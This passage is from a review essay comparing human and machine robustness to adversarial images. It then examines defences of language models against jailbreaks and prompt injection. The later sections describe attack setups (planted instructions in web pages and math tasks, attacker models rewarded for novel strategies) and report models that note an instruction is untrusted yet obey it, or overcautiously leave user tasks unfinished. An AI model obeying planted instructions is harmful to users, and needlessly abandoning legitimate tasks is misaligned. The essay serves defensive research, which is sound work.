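Combining the methods would give stronger evidence. Researchers could train one network on brain data and an otherwise identical network on shuffled brain data, then attack both with AutoAttack and with attacks designed for them. They could also search for pictures that the two networks label differently and ask people which label is right. If the first network withstood the attacks better and matched people's judgments more often, it would be much harder to attribute its robustness to a side effect of training.

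## How easily are people themselves fooled?

The case for imitating human vision rests on the assumption that people withstand the attacks that defeat networks. Researchers have been testing this assumption since 2018, and their results depend a good deal on the task. Many of the experiments make people choose between two answers and measure whether altering the picture shifts their choice. Such a shift is much weaker evidence of vulnerability than a confident error, such as a network's near-certainty that a cat is a truck.

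### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues could not compute gradients for a brain, so they relied on transfer. They altered each picture until it fooled ten networks at once, on the theory that such a picture might fool people too. Some of the networks had an extra first layer that blurred the picture towards its edges, as the eye does. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, four times the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

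Thirty-eight people took part. In each session they chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. A picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of random high-contrast pattern to interrupt further processing, and the person pressed one of two buttons.

People made more mistakes on the altered pictures, but any damage to a picture might have that effect. Elsayed and colleagues therefore tested the same alterations turned upside down before being added to the pictures. This kept the amount of damage the same, but the upside-down alterations hardly ever fooled networks. People made more mistakes when the alterations were the right way up than when they were upside down. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appears to be the same experiment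 and puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points.

In another condition, neither answer was right. People might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They picked the attacker's chosen class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the alterations steered people's choices as well as making the pictures harder to see.

Wichmann and Geirhos argue that this does not prove that people have adversarial examples. Even on unaltered pictures, participants were right only about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The paired classes look alike, and the pictures extended well beyond the sharp centre of vision. Wichmann and Geirhos consider these choices sensible for detecting a small effect, but not a test of ordinary recognition.

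More time reduces these errors but may not eliminate them. Elsayed and colleagues say that people with no time limit generally still saw the original class. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time on the cats and dogs, the error rate was 13.5%, compared with 8.9% for the control pictures. They accept that some of this difference may be due to alterations that hid important details.

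### Guessing what a network will answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested whether people could guess how a network labels an image. Several of their experiments used patterns that look like nothing in particular but AlexNet labels "bagel" or "pinwheel". In one, 200 people saw 48 such patterns, each with AlexNet's label and a random other label, and chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time. When all 48 labels were available for every pattern, 88% of participants agreed with AlexNet more often than chance.

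The 88% is a share of participants, not of answers. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, point out that someone guessing among 48 labels for 48 patterns will get one match on average, so two matches were enough to put a participant above chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of the people with exactly one match. By this measure, 45% of participants guessing at random would have counted as agreeing with the network.

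The average participant matched AlexNet on about 10% of the patterns, compared with 2% for guessing. None of the 335 people in the two versions of this experiment matched it on half or more. One version asked people what the pattern was, without mentioning a machine, and average agreement was again about 10%.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were guessing from colour and rough outline. They asked people to choose among four labels for each of ten patterns. When the alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the alternatives shared the pattern's obvious features, that figure fell to 28.5%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. For a glowing orange curve that the network labelled a volcano, for example, these alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The network had more than 99% confidence in its label, out of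 a thousand possible classes.

Even strong agreement would not have shown that the pictures fooled people, because someone can guess that a network will label an orange curve a volcano without seeing a volcano in it themselves.

### Small changes and unhurried choices

Veerabadran and colleagues' later experiments used smaller changes and no time limit. In one, 389 people compared two versions of the same photograph, each altered towards a different class unrelated to what the photograph showed. For example, they might see two pictures of an omelette and have to say which looked more like a cat. The changes ranged from 2/255 to 16/255 per pixel value.

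At a perturbation size of 2/255, people picked the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time. The effect was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the change. Asking about the other class shifted people's choices towards the other picture, so they weren't just picking the cleaner one.

A network that had played no part in making the alterations chose the intended version 85.3% of the time. Suppose that the alteration decides the answer on a share p of the trials and that the rest are coin flips. The intended version then wins at a rate of

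p + (1 − p)/2.

A rate of 52% means that p is 4%, and a rate of 85.3% means that it is about 71%.

A person who makes such a choice still sees an omelette. Participants who had to classify single altered pictures made relatively few mistakes, even at 16/255. The experiment shows that people are slightly sensitive to patterns that networks rely on heavily. This fits the view of Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial changes contain real information about classes, but it doesn't show that tiny changes can make people misidentify things.

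The alterations influenced people's judgments whether they came from convolutional networks or from self-attention networks, a newer design with little resemblance to the visual cortex. When people compared the two directly, they found the self-attention versions more like the intended class. Those alterations followed the image's edges more closely, and people tended to prefer whichever version had the stronger edges.

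### Larger changes that alter what people see

People's answers changed far more when the alterations came from robust networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered images using PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet50 and showed them to 119 people recruited online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds with no masking pattern, and people chose among nine classes, such as dog, frog and crab.

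With changes of Euclidean length 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original class. When the attacker aimed for a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Changes of the same length made with an ordinary network had little effect, as did blending in a real picture of the target class. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds also made little difference.

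These pictures have 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so a change of length 30, spread evenly, would alter each value by about 20/255. The usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 allows a length of at most 6.1, about a fifth as much. A length of 30 is still modest compared with the typical distance between two ImageNet photographs, which is 130, and people cope easily with random noise of that strength. People also needed about twice as large a change as the networks did for the same disruption.

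Whether Gaziv and colleagues fooled anyone depends on what the altered pictures show. If a viewer with plenty of time would also call one a crab, then a small change has turned the photograph into a picture of a crab, and "crab" is the right answer. Elsayed and colleagues could call their participants' answers mistakes because the same people gave the original label when they had time. Gaziv and colleagues scored answers against the label of the starting photograph and never showed a picture for as long as a second, so their results don't show what people would have answered with more time.

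Some much more obvious changes barely affect people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested six people on photographs altered with geometric masks. With ten classes and no time limit, they averaged more than 93% accuracy at every level of difficulty, while the accuracy of several networks fell from the easy level onwards. However, the experimenters chose this mask pattern for its effect on networks, and nobody searched for the pattern that would most confuse a person.

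### What a fair test would require

Nobody can properly search for the adversarial images that would fool a person. PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which we can't get from a brain. Attacks that need no gradients, such as Square Attack, rely on consistent answers, like those from a network with fixed weights and no randomness. But Wichmann and Geirhos note that human answers are partly random and depend on what the person saw before. People's answers also change as they get tired and learn.

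The noise alone means that such a search needs a very large number of answers. An experimenter needs about 4,900 answers to tell a true rate of 52% from 50% at the usual statistical standards (a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection). That is enough to test whether one change helps slightly, and a black-box attack may need thousands of such comparisons for a single picture.

Every experiment described so far used alterations generated with artificial networks. Empirical researchers would consider a defence largely untested if it had survived only transferred attacks, and the same applies to human vision. Gaziv and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as lower bounds on how often changes that fool people exist.

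Wichmann and Geirhos set out what would persuade them that people have adversarial examples in the sense that networks do. For an arbitrary picture x that people label correctly, and an arbitrary wrong label t chosen in advance, the attacker must find a change δ such that

‖δ‖∞ ≤ 0.01 and a person labels x + δ as t.

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the limit is about 2.5/255. In their example, an ordinary ResNet50 classifies a photograph of bananas as a crocodile after a change of this size. They believe no such change exists for people, because people rely on shape and a tiny change can't alter an object's outline much. They call this the crocodile conjecture and say they would love to be proven wrong. Difficult photographs, ambiguous drawings and optical illusions don't count as counterexamples, because they are special pictures, while an attacker can fool a network starting from almost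 any picture.

The proposed demonstration is also a forced choice, between "banana" and "crocodile", with the picture in the centre of the gaze for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds. It would be much more convincing because the picture shows bananas, so one of the two answers is plainly right.

| Test | Largest change | Viewing time | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 32/255 per value | 63 or 71 ms | Two similar classes, one of them right | 4 to 9 points more errors than with upside-down alterations |
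| Veerabadran and colleagues | 2/255 per value | No limit | Which of two versions looks more like an unrelated class | 52%, where chance is 50% |
| Gaziv and colleagues | Euclidean length 30 | 200 ms | Nine classes | About 60% chose the attacker's class, where chance is 11% |
| Crocodile conjecture | 0.01 per value | At least 100 to 200 ms | Banana or crocodile | No reported success |

The smallest changes in Veerabadran and colleagues' study were within the limit but didn't make people misname anything. Those in Gaziv and colleagues' study did change what people called the picture, but they were nearly eight times the limit. The conjecture looks plausible, though researchers have tested it only with transferred attacks.

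It also contrasts people with ordinary networks, but robust networks are closer to people. The most robust classifier that Reznik and colleagues used still classified most pictures correctly at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and it would do at least as well against an attack with a smaller budget and a single target label such as "crocodile".

### How much like a crocodile?

Judging whether an altered picture has come to resemble something else requires a scale. Yang and Zhou proposed one in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (October 2026) for attacks on models such as CLIP that match pictures to text. Attackers often report that the model scores the altered picture as more similar to the target text. But the attack is designed to raise that score, so the score would rise whether or not anything else could recognise the target.

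Yang and Zhou distinguish five levels of evidence: the attacker intends a certain target, the attacked model's score rises, an independent model recognises the target, the change affects other tasks such as captioning, and people see the target in a study whose analysis was fixed in advance. Evidence at one level doesn't establish the next.

For the independent model, they measure how far the alteration raises the target's score relative to the other classes, and subtract the average rise for 16 randomly chosen labels:

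S = D(target) − average of D(other labels).

To calibrate the score S, Yang and Zhou blended real pictures of the target class into the originals. A half-and-half blend scored about 5.4, which they used as the reference level. Attacks on six models averaged between 0.08 and 0.39 at a perturbation budget of 4/255. None reached 5.4 even at 64/255, though the best scored 5.2. When they repeated the calibration, the half-and-half blend scored about 4.7, so they left the three closest cases undecided.

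They tested only machines and left the human study to future work, but the same method would suit experiments on people. Veerabadran and colleagues' 52% would be easier to interpret if someone measured how much of a real cat picture an experimenter must blend into a picture of an omelette to get the same result. Gaziv and colleagues partly ran this control with their blended pictures. Blending had no effect at a length of 30, so the robust network's alterations were far more efficient than adding a faint picture of the target.

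### Human accuracy and the CIFAR-10 ceiling

If attacks within the usual budget sometimes change what people see, no classifier should score 100% on the benchmark. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the size of this effect in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures under AutoAttack at 8/255. Three team members labelled the altered versions of those pictures, then the originals.

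People labelled about 64% of the altered pictures correctly on average. If they were also right on all 7,371 pictures that the network got right, their accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%. GPT-4, given the same task, would reach 85.31%.

The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid because too few of the four labellers had recognised the original class confidently enough. Some of these showed nothing clear. In the other 39%, the attack had produced what looked like an object of a different class, and most people made the same mistake as the network, much as Tramèr and colleagues had expected.

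Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%. On the full set, the network is about 17 points behind people and 26 points behind a perfect score. The full-set human estimate is close to the level at which Bartoldson and colleagues expect adversarial training to stop improving. They calculate that current methods would need thousands of years on a leading supercomputer to reach that level.

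The 90% is a rough figure. It comes from three people on the team that built the network, a small and unusual sample. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so part of the shortfall arises because the photographs are tiny and hard to recognise even when unaltered. The estimate also assumes that people would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 pictures, which pushes it up. Bartoldson and colleagues put some of the pictures in a public quiz so that others could improve on the estimate, but no later one for CIFAR-10 seems to have appeared.

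The ceiling may also change as networks improve. AutoAttack produced these pictures by attacking one very robust network, and Gaziv and colleagues found that alterations made with robust networks affect people much more than those made with ordinary ones. Attacks on better networks may therefore turn more of the test pictures into something else. A fixed list of invalid pictures would then go out of date, and people would have to check the altered pictures again for each new leading network.

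For now, Bartoldson and colleagues' figure of 7% of test pictures is the best guide to how many failures on the leaderboard should not count against the model.

### Can arguments fool people in the same way?

People also reason about what they see, and an attacker might target that reasoning instead. Three AI safety researchers debated this in a 2018 online discussion, which Wei Dai opened by asking why so few people had drawn the parallel with machine learning. Dai suggested that because evolution built people partly out of learned modules, with no foresight, their judgements about what is good might fail on unusual inputs, as a classifier's do. Dai had previously thought of human failures as rare bugs, but the parallel suggested that people judge sensibly only within a small region of familiar situations and badly outside it.

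Rohin Shah thought the analogy between people and classifiers was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and have some sense of what they know. Someone who reaches a strange answer by intuition can stop, notice that the situation is odd and work through it. Shah expected quick value judgements to go badly wrong in unfamiliar environments, but was less sure that careful reasoning would. Explicit reasoning has worked well in environments very different from those in which people evolved, whereas classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data.

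Dai replied that explicit reasoning also has adversarial examples, which are arguments that are extremely persuasive but wrong. Intuition and reasoning can check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. But this check can fail when both err in the same direction, as when people reason towards a conclusion they already want, or when one is confident enough to override the other. Even people who notice the confusion may not know what to do about it. Dai thought these checks might usually be enough against human persuaders but would probably fail against a much more powerful search for persuasive arguments. Cults and conspiracy theories show that human persuaders already succeed sometimes.

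Rohin Shah agreed that such arguments probably exist, but said the record of explicit reasoning makes the case less clear than it is for classifiers.

Paul Christiano accepted that some inputs make people behave badly, and that deliberating well is much harder than manipulating someone's values. But he asked what the analogy with security flaws in machine learning adds, since the details of the problem and the available remedies are quite different. Someone could accept the analogy completely and still not know what to do next. Dai answered that the analogy should change how much people trust human judgement and how hard they expect the problem to be. Christiano described the remaining disagreement as a mild one about priorities.

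The vision experiments give each of them some support. Elsayed and colleagues' participants did better with more time, as Rohin Shah would expect. But Veerabadran and colleagues' participants had unlimited time and still leaned slightly toward the answer the attacker wanted. People can't reason their way past an influence they don't notice. Christiano's doubt is the hardest to answer with this evidence. A perturbation budget defines "almost the same picture" precisely, but no comparable measure exists for arguments. The original photograph also provides a label to check against, but when an argument changes someone's mind, an observer needs some independent way to tell whether it misled or informed them.

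Dai suggested that people might eventually reach correct judgements given enough time and discussion with well-meaning people, though perhaps only if they are especially good at reasoning. An experiment could use such a group's settled view as the standard and measure how far a misleading argument moves people with less time away from that view. Nobody in the discussion reported trying this.

### What human robustness proves

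People have resisted tiny changes designed to fool neural networks, but they have never faced an attack designed to fool people. Their resistance is therefore too little evidence for the existence-proof argument, which holds that human perception shows robustness is possible.

Elsayed and colleagues saw two possible explanations for why their images stopped fooling people who had more time to look. Feedback within the visual system may actually make people more robust when they have time, in which case it would be worth copying in network designs. Or people with more time may be just as vulnerable, but to changes that researchers can't find using networks without feedback. In that case, a network with copied feedback might resist attacks designed on other networks but still fail against attacks computed from its own gradients.

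Feedback can't be strictly necessary for robustness. Wichmann and Geirhos point out that any network with feedback that runs for a finite time can be unrolled into a deeper network without feedback that computes exactly the same thing. Human robustness would therefore prove that a suitable computation exists, but not that ordinary kinds of network can't perform it.

Elsayed and colleagues also suggested that if people turned out to be easy to fool, security research should perhaps aim for systems that stay safe even when one component fails. Bartoldson and colleagues go further and take their results to support the view that making models more human-like will not solve the problem. That is right if solving it means never failing, but a network as good as their three labellers would still be far ahead of anything on the leaderboard. Whether such a network is possible remains open, because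 the labellers' 90% was measured on attacks aimed at a network, while any classifier on the leaderboard has to withstand attacks aimed at itself.

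## Should language models be defended by imitating human reasoning?

Researchers who defend language models face a similar choice between theory-driven and empirical methods. The theory-driven proposal is to copy how people think through a suspicious request before acting on it.

A language model is a program that continues text, and developers train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make the model produce content its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that an outsider plants in material the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page, to make the model do something the user didn't ask for. The model should usually refuse a jailbreak, but it should ignore a prompt injection and still finish the user's task.

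### What changes when the input is text

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that these problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate than those posed by altered pictures. Two of the co-authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, broke many of the image defences.

A program can check whether an attack on an image classifier succeeded, because success means the label changed. An attack on a language model succeeds if the answer is harmful, but harm has no formal definition, so researchers usually have a second language model judge the answers. Rando and colleagues point out that many of these judges count any answer except a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge can also score almost perfectly, because it misses the same harmful answers as the judge.

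The set of possible inputs to a language model has no natural limit. A perturbation budget makes sense for pictures because the right label depends on the picture, so an attack must stay close to the original. But a developer who never wants a model to explain how to build a bomb wants that rule to hold for every prompt. The attack therefore has no original text to stay close to, and the perturbation budget has no obvious equivalent.

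Strong attacks on language models are hard to find automatically because text consists of separate symbols. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly but can't move slightly from one word to another, so the gradient is a poor guide. Rando and colleagues report that skilled people still find better attacks than programs do. The agents in *Claudini* have since improved on the automatic methods, but text has no equivalent of AutoAttack that everyone accepts as a minimum test.

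A failed attack on a language model is hard to interpret. If an attack on an image classifier fails even with no limit on how much it can change the image, the attack must be malfunctioning. Leo Schwinn and colleagues note in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this check doesn't work for text. Attackers on language models already have no such limit, and their automatic attacks often fail even against undefended models.

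### Millière's argument

In *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025), the philosopher Raphaël Millière blames the most stubborn jailbreaks on the way developers train models. Developers first show a model examples of instructions and good responses. They then have people compare several responses to the same prompt, train a second model to predict which response people will prefer, and adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. Millière argues as follows:

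1. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and in some situations no response satisfies all three norms.
2. Training on people's preferences gives a model dispositions to respond in certain ways to certain kinds of prompt. It doesn't give the model a way to decide between norms.
3. When norms conflict, the model therefore follows whichever disposition the wording triggers most strongly, and the attacker chooses the wording.
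4. People face similar conflicts, but they can stop and weigh the norms against each other.
5. Models therefore need a capacity for the same kind of deliberation.

Millière calls the effect of current training shallow in two senses. First, the training makes unwanted abilities harder to reach but doesn't remove them. Studies cited in the paper found that it mainly changes the first few words of a response, and that a little further training can undo it. Second, the training generalises only to similar prompts. A model that has learned not to explain how to build a bomb will probably also refuse to explain how to build a missile, but it may not recognise a less familiar request that would do as much harm.

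One possible objection is that models fail because they misunderstand the situation, not because they weigh norms badly. Millière replies that the same models can usually spot an implausible story when asked about it directly, and that many conflicts would remain even if everything the user said were true. The reply shows that the models have the relevant knowledge, but they may still fail to apply it to the request, which isn't obviously a failure of moral reasoning.

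### The moral psychology

The account of deliberation comes from the philosopher W. D. Ross, who wrote in 1930 that a duty such as keeping a promise counts for something but can be outweighed by a stronger one. If someone can prevent a serious accident only by breaking a promise, both duties count, but preventing the accident counts for more. The person weighs the two duties to decide what to do, all things considered.

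Millière uses dual-process theories from psychology to explain how people manage this. Fast, automatic and often emotional responses come first. People use slower thinking to monitor these responses and notice when they clash with a principle, and can then override them. With practice, the conclusions of slow thinking also reshape the fast responses.

The same research shows that slow thinking often fails to start. People fall back on their first reaction when they are under time pressure, mental load or distress. Fraudsters exploit this to trick employees into giving out confidential information, often by making the request seem urgent.

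Millière still holds that people are far more resilient than models. That seems plausible, but it rests on examples and on the difficulty of imagining a person falling for the known attacks, not on a comparison of people and models under the same pressure. The conditions are also uneven, as they were for vision. Attackers can try thousands of wordings on a model that forgets each attempt, while a fraudster may get only one or two tries at an employee who remembers the last one. The employee can also phone the colleague who supposedly sent the request, or ask a manager. Some of people's resilience may come from these habits and procedures rather than from moral reasoning. Wei Dai and Rohin Shah's 2018 exchange left open the similar question of whether careful reasoning protects people from arguments designed to mislead them.

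Millière accepts that deliberation sometimes fails people but expects that machines could do better, since hurry and fatigue don't affect them in the same way. For its reasoning to count as genuine deliberation, a model would at least have to detect conflicts between norms in unfamiliar situations, assess how much each norm matters there, resolve the conflicts by weighing the norms, and behave in line with the conclusion.

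### Does reasoning text do the same work?

Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 write out intermediate steps before they answer. This looks like deliberation, and it has made models much better at mathematics and programming. DeepSeek trained R1 to do this largely by giving it problems whose answers a program can check.

When Millière tested R1, its reasoning text sometimes included a safety concern that was not reflected in the answer. In another case, R1 properly refused in its answer, but its reasoning text contained the harmful information. These examples were selected, so they show that such failures happen but not how often. They also come from a model trained to reason mainly on problems with one right answer, which is poor preparation for weighing norms.

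Slow thinking protects people because it can override their first response. Written reasoning can do the same for a model, because the model produces each word of its answer from all the text before it, including its own reasoning. But that text also includes the attacker's words, which may still influence the answer more than the conclusion of the reasoning does. Researchers can test whether the reasoning helps by attacking the same model with and without it.

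### Teaching models to reason about rules

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method close to what Millière recommends. Its rationale is that ordinary models have to answer instantly, and have to work out the safety rules from labelled examples without ever seeing them. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. Give the model a range of requests together with the relevant safety rules, and collect its reasoning and answers. A second model that can see the rules filters out the poor ones.
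3. Delete the rules from the requests and train the model on what is left, so that it learns to recall the rules and reason about them by itself.
4. Let the model practise on further requests, with the second model scoring its answers against the rules.

OpenAI reports that o1 was better at both resisting jailbreaks and answering harmless requests, taken together, than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both matter because a model can resist every jailbreak by refusing everything.

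Millière finds the method promising but far from sufficient. On one benchmark, o1 failed against 28% of attacks that used the most effective jailbreak techniques. On a public testing platform, attackers succeeded slightly more often against o1 than against GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before it answers. The two models also differ in many other ways, so neither the good results nor the bad ones show what the reasoning contributed.

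*STAR-1* (2025) made the method easier to study by providing written policies for eight categories of harm and about a thousand training examples. It notes that earlier papers had not supplied concrete policies or datasets. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which training on simple reasoning made models about as safe as training on more elaborate reasoning. This casts some doubt on the idea that careful weighing is what makes the models safer. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trains weaker models on safety reasoning written by stronger ones, and attributes unsafe behaviour to the base model. This fits Millière's point that safety training leaves the original abilities in place, and suggests that training on reasoning doesn't remove them either.

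### Longer reasoning

*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) varied how much compute two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, used for reasoning. The study used no adversarial training and gave the models no information about the attacks.

Most of the tasks had a clear right answer. In one group, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore everything inside a marked stretch of text. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus 1, or seven times the right answer. In another task, the model looked up a fact on a web page that also contained planted instructions to output a particular word.

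On these tasks, longer reasoning generally made attacks less likely to succeed, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The success rate sometimes rose at first, because a model also needs some reasoning to do what the attacker wants. Longer reasoning also improves ordinary performance, whereas defences for image classifiers usually reduce it. OpenAI described the results as "initial evidence" in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), its announcement of the paper.

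Requests for help with wrongdoing were the main exception. Attackers often found requests that the rules didn't clearly forbid, and more reasoning did not reliably reduce their success. Graders often disagreed about whether the answers broke the rules.

Zaremba and colleagues compare the safety rules to a law and the model to a judge. More time to think makes the judge more reliable but doesn't close loopholes in the law. They list four conditions for a model to respond safely: it can tell instructions from data, adequate rules exist, it has learned the rules, and it can apply them to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments address only the last condition.

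The results therefore support a narrower claim than Millière's. Ignoring a marked stretch of text requires no weighing, because the developer has already said which instruction takes priority. Longer reasoning helped the models apply a clear rule like this, but it helped less with requests where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, which is where Millière expects deliberation to matter most. The grading may explain part of this difference, because it's hard to say a model has failed when it answers a request that isn't clearly against the rules.

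Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models, including versions of R1 and Qwen3, but only when the reasoning was hidden from attackers. When attackers could read it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

A simple calculation suggests one reason. Suppose that each 100 words of reasoning have a 1% chance of containing something the model should withhold. The chance that it appears somewhere in n such stretches is

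1 − 0.99ⁿ,

or about 10% after 1,000 words and 40% after 5,000. The comparison with people gave no warning of this problem, because a fraudster can't read an employee's thoughts. Some companies hide their models' reasoning, but Wu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes extract it, and that models that use tools while reasoning remain vulnerable. Millière adds that hiding the reasoning makes it harder for outsiders to check a model for weaknesses.

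The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the attacker's other abilities. Zaremba and colleagues included images in their tests, but none were designed to attack the model under test. Other researchers had altered some of them to fool Google's Bard, and the rest were unusual natural photographs. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2026) reports that the benefit fades when attackers can use gradients or inputs other than text. It argues that reasoning can still help in these cases if the model can understand an unfamiliar input through its familiar parts.

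### Checking each action against the user's request

Many published defences for language models, like those for image classifiers, have failed once attackers adapted to them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, think that existing defences against prompt injection fail because they try to recognise planted instructions, which an attacker can always reword. The attacker can't reword the user's request. Their method, RETA, therefore trains a model to make two checks in its reasoning before each action:

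- Does anything in the material it has just read try to steer it away from the user's task?
- Does the next action follow from the user's request alone?

This is much simpler than weighing norms, because the user's request always takes priority over instructions in the material.

In the first stage of training, an attacking model writes planted instructions and tries them on an undefended model. It earns one reward when an attack works and another when its strategy is new, because an attacker rewarded only for success tends to repeat what worked before. In the second stage, the defending model trains on the successful attacks. It earns rewards for not carrying out the planted instruction, for finishing the user's task and, with less weight, for making the two checks.

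Before building the full RETA method, He and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on examples of safe behaviour with and without reasoning. The table also shows the results for full RETA.

| Training | Success of fixed attacks | Success of one adaptive attack | User's task completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Safe examples without reasoning | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
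| Safe examples with reasoning | 4.19% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Full RETA | 2.90% | 7.50% | 60.8% |

The two middle rows are good evidence that adding reasoning text to the training examples can help, since it made the model both safer and better at ordinary tasks. The safety gain was much larger against fixed attacks than against the adaptive one, where the difference was 5 of 40 test cases. The rows don't show whether the content of the reasoning matters, because examples with reasoning are also longer and give the model more to learn from. Training another copy on equally long reasoning about something irrelevant would help settle this, as shuffled brain data did in the vision experiments.

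Training on varied attacks contributed at least as much. When the defending model trained only on fixed attacks, the adaptive attack succeeded in 50.0% of cases. Training on the attacking model's varied output cut this to 17.5%, and adding the reasoning and the combined rewards cut it further to 7.5%. Most of the gain in that comparison came from finding many different attacks and training on them, which is an empirical method.

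He and colleagues then ran six adaptive attacks against Qwen3-4B and another small model, Llama-3.1-8B. The attackers could observe the defended model's behaviour and revise their instructions, but they couldn't use its gradients. With RETA, the attacks' average success rate was 2.92% on Qwen and 3.75% on Llama. It was 12.5% and 5.00% with MetaSecAlign, the strongest competing defence, and 32.1% and 14.2% with no defence.

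These percentages come from few cases. Six attacks on 40 cases make 240 trials per model. RETA failed in 7 trials on Qwen and 9 on Llama, compared with 30 and 12 for MetaSecAlign. The three-trial lead on Llama could easily be chance. The most successful attack on Qwen worked in 3 of 40 cases, so its true success rate could be from about 2% to 20%. However, He and colleagues deliberately chose cases in which the undefended model was vulnerable, which made the test harder than a random sample.

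RETA's safety on Qwen also came with lower task completion. Under adaptive attack, the model finished the user's task 55.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. He et al. found that the model sometimes treats everything it has read as untrustworthy, including details the user's task requires, and leaves the task unfinished.

In some of the remaining security failures, the model writes that an instruction is untrusted and then carries it out. The training scored whether the whole task ended well and whether the reasoning included the right checks, but not whether each action matched the reasoning before it. Millière and colleagues suggest rewarding that match directly. These failures bear on Millière's argument because people also act against their better judgement, so a model could imitate human reasoning faithfully and still have this weakness.

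### The case for simpler problems

Rando and colleagues acknowledge, citing Zaremba and colleagues, that newer models seem harder to attack, but reply that typical attacks may be failing more often while the worst case has hardly improved. The difference matters because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success.

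Rando and colleagues also consider the argument that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial pictures, because an image classifier must still label a picture of a cat correctly, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain content altogether. They answer that the same knowledge can take many forms, some of them harmless in isolation, so it is hard to define what avoiding it altogether would mean or to check that a model does so.

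Rando and colleagues advise separating two reasons for doing the research. Showing that a deployed system can cause immediate harm is useful even if nobody can measure the harm exactly. Researchers who want to understand robustness should choose problems they can define formally, as they did with small changes to images. If they can't solve those, Rando and colleagues see little hope for the vaguer ones.

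Schwinn and colleagues say that current benchmarks mix up how robust a model is with what its developer wanted it to do. For example, some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, even when the developer never trained the model to avoid it. They propose testing one narrow behaviour at a time, such as whether a model can be made to use slurs, which a program can detect without a judge.

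They also suggest training a model to withhold a secret key unless it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers then know that a successful input exists, so if an attack method fails to find one, the method is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues' test for image defences works on the same principle, by planting an adversarial example near every picture. Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to run such tests on open models that don't change, because companies often update their models without saying how.

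The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues themselves discuss, is that simple tests may miss what matters in practice. People found some of the most serious weaknesses in language models by experimenting with real systems, after automatic attacks had missed them. Defenders can also use a separate program to read a model's answer and block it if it is harmful, an option they didn't have with image labels. A test of the model alone would not measure this protection.

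It should be possible to test the conflicts between norms that Millière considers the root of the problem in a simple setting, though a theory-driven researcher could also object that narrow tests leave them out. Researchers could invent two rules for an artificial task, state which one takes priority in which circumstances, and measure how often the model follows the right rule as the prompt more strongly favors the wrong one. Zaremba and colleagues' mathematical tasks come close, since they have exact answers and a clear rule about what to ignore. They lack only a rule whose priority depends on the circumstances.

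### Google's experience with Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind tested successive versions of its Gemini models. The models became much more capable, but their robustness did not improve similarly. Models that were better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack, because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. Shi and colleagues don't expect general progress to fix this in the short term without "intentional reasoning", and they cite Zaremba and colleagues' results as preliminary evidence that such reasoning can help.

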